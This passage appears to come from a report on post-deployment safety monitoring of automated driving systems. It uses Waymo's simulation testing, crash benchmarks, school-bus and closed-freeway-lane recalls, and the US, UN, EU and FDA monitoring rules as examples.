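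Engineers rebuild each new failure in the simulator. If the unrepaired software does not fail there too, they have to correct the simulator first, because it can't show that a repair works. Once the simulated failure matches the real one, they can vary it, repair the software and retest. They should reserve some variations for the retest and not use them in the repair work.

### How Waymo compares simulation with the road

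Waymo has published more about this process than most operators, which also makes the weaknesses easier to see. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes simulated deployments, which Waymo uses to estimate how often its cars would crash and to compare them with human drivers. Staff check the simulator's assumptions on a closed course. For example, if the simulated car avoids a collision by braking hard, they need to know that the real car would respond the same way to the same braking. The company concluded that neither simulation nor real driving alone could justify releasing the cars.

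*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) covers more than 13,000 scenarios for San Francisco and Phoenix. Waymo's software met the required standard, set by comparison with a reference model, for both collisions and serious injuries. The engineers also checked whether the scenarios covered the difficulties that test cars had encountered on the road. Compared with the previous release, the software had got worse in one group of scenarios where a pedestrian crosses in front of the car. It still met the standard, so a pass or fail result alone would not have shown the decline.

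After release, Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers. It counts its own crashes from reports that a federal order requires, so other researchers can repeat the analysis. Through June 2026, Waymo had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77. The benchmark assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56, and Waymo's crash rate would be 74% below it instead of 82%.

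Those figures combine every software version since the service began, so they respond slowly to a new fault. Quartz (2026) gives a total of over 220 million miles through March. If the injury rate had doubled between April and June, the published reduction would have fallen only from 82% to about 79%. Raw counts can make safety appear to worsen when the fleet is simply driving more. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while its analysis of federal data showed fewer crashes per million miles.

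A crash comparison also can't reveal dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused a crash, such as the school bus violations and the freeway incidents.

### School buses

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's software already had features to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The August 2025 release changed how the software predicted how other road users would move. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on.

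Waymo gave this explanation to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which includes most of the dates below. NHTSA began its own inquiry after media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Waymo releases the software, which reaches most cars in mid-September |
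| 22 September | First known incident, which Waymo finds through its monitoring |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an inquiry |
| October | Waymo's engineers investigate a rising rate of incidents and find the cause |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee approves an urgent repair |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the repair in stages |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |

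Through monitoring, engineers noticed a rising rate and found a fault that the tests before release had missed. But eight weeks passed between the first known incident and the last repair, during which Waymo's cars received 12 citations, though no collisions occurred. Installing the repair in stages was a sensible precaution against a second fault, but it left some cars running the faulty version for longer.

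A temporary restriction would have been faster than a software fix. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 incidents. It asked Waymo to stop driving when children were being picked up and dropped off, according to an email from NHTSA. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that a 20th citation followed after Waymo said it had fixed the problem.

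An incident on 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigator, reports that an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin. The software then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Michigan, who wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Repeating the August fault in a simulator would not have exposed this one, because the deployed system includes the people who answer its questions. Cameras on the bus photograph vehicles that pass its stop arms, providing a record of outcomes that does not depend on the car's operator.

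On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a second inquiry, into whether the repair had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it. This is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show that the repair had no effect, because the faulty software was in use for only about three months, while the period after the repair lasted nearly a year and the fleet was growing.

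Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, but someone has to notice a violation before a citation can be issued, and schools close for the summer. Comparing the number of violations per 1,000 encounters with stopped school buses before and after the repair would provide much better evidence than either side's count.

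### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. At the launch, its software engineering director, Pierre Kreitmann, said that construction and police activity can be different on freeways (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Waymo therefore knew about these conditions, but its tests had not revealed every way its cars could mishandle them.

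On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car drove past a ramp closure sign into planned roadworks in Phoenix, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed these entries to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both.

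Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, began updating its software on 16 June and began resuming freeway service on 25 June. The update did not solve the problem, and Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department cited the failure of earlier restrictions and corrective actions to prevent these incidents.

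Waymo stopped freeway service nationwide and filed another recall on 19 November. Rivers reports that the recall covers 4,488 vehicles. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents and was still working on a repair.

The 13 entries in April and May happened on only three days. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so these were not 13 independent failures. A sequential test that treated them as independent would overstate the evidence about the overall rate. But a cluster of identical mistakes is still a good reason to restrict the whole fleet, because every car shares the fault.

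Deciding when to lift a restriction is harder. The number of closures handled correctly is a better standard than a fixed number of weeks without an incident, because the cars may encounter few closures in that time. By the rule of three, about 300 independent closures, all handled correctly, would support a failure rate below 1%. At a 1% failure rate, a fleet that encountered 1,000 closures a month would still enter about ten of them. The closures would also need to include different arrangements of cones, signs and lighting.

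Operating restrictions can also fail. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo found in spring 2026 that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. While it worked on a permanent repair, the company had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April, according to NHTSA. In May it still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets.

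### Legal duties to monitor

In the United States, manufacturers must report safety defects, and operators of automated cars must report crashes. Much of the public evidence about Waymo comes from these reports, but the reporting rules do not require operators to publish predicted failure rates and compare them with actual results.

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, goes further for automated lane-keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed on motorways. Manufacturers must monitor safety-relevant incidents in use, deal with any gaps they find and report critical incidents to the authority that approved the vehicle. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving in general that also includes in-service monitoring. The United States does not apply these UN approval rules, so they do not govern Waymo's American fleet.

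Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a monitoring plan and to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime. Monitoring must be proportionate to the risk, but the article sets no sample size or alarm threshold. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the later one covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Article 72 largely doesn't apply to cars because the EU approves them under separate legislation.

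In the United States, makers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. These reports can miss a gradual decline in accuracy, because a doctor may never know that a prediction was slightly worse. Without adding new requirements, the FDA asked in September 2025 for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use, including how to detect drift and what should trigger a response.

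The FDA lets medical device manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future software changes and how the company will test them. If the agency authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application each time. A hospital that uses such a device should therefore record which software version produced each result, since performance measured in January may not apply to a version released in March.
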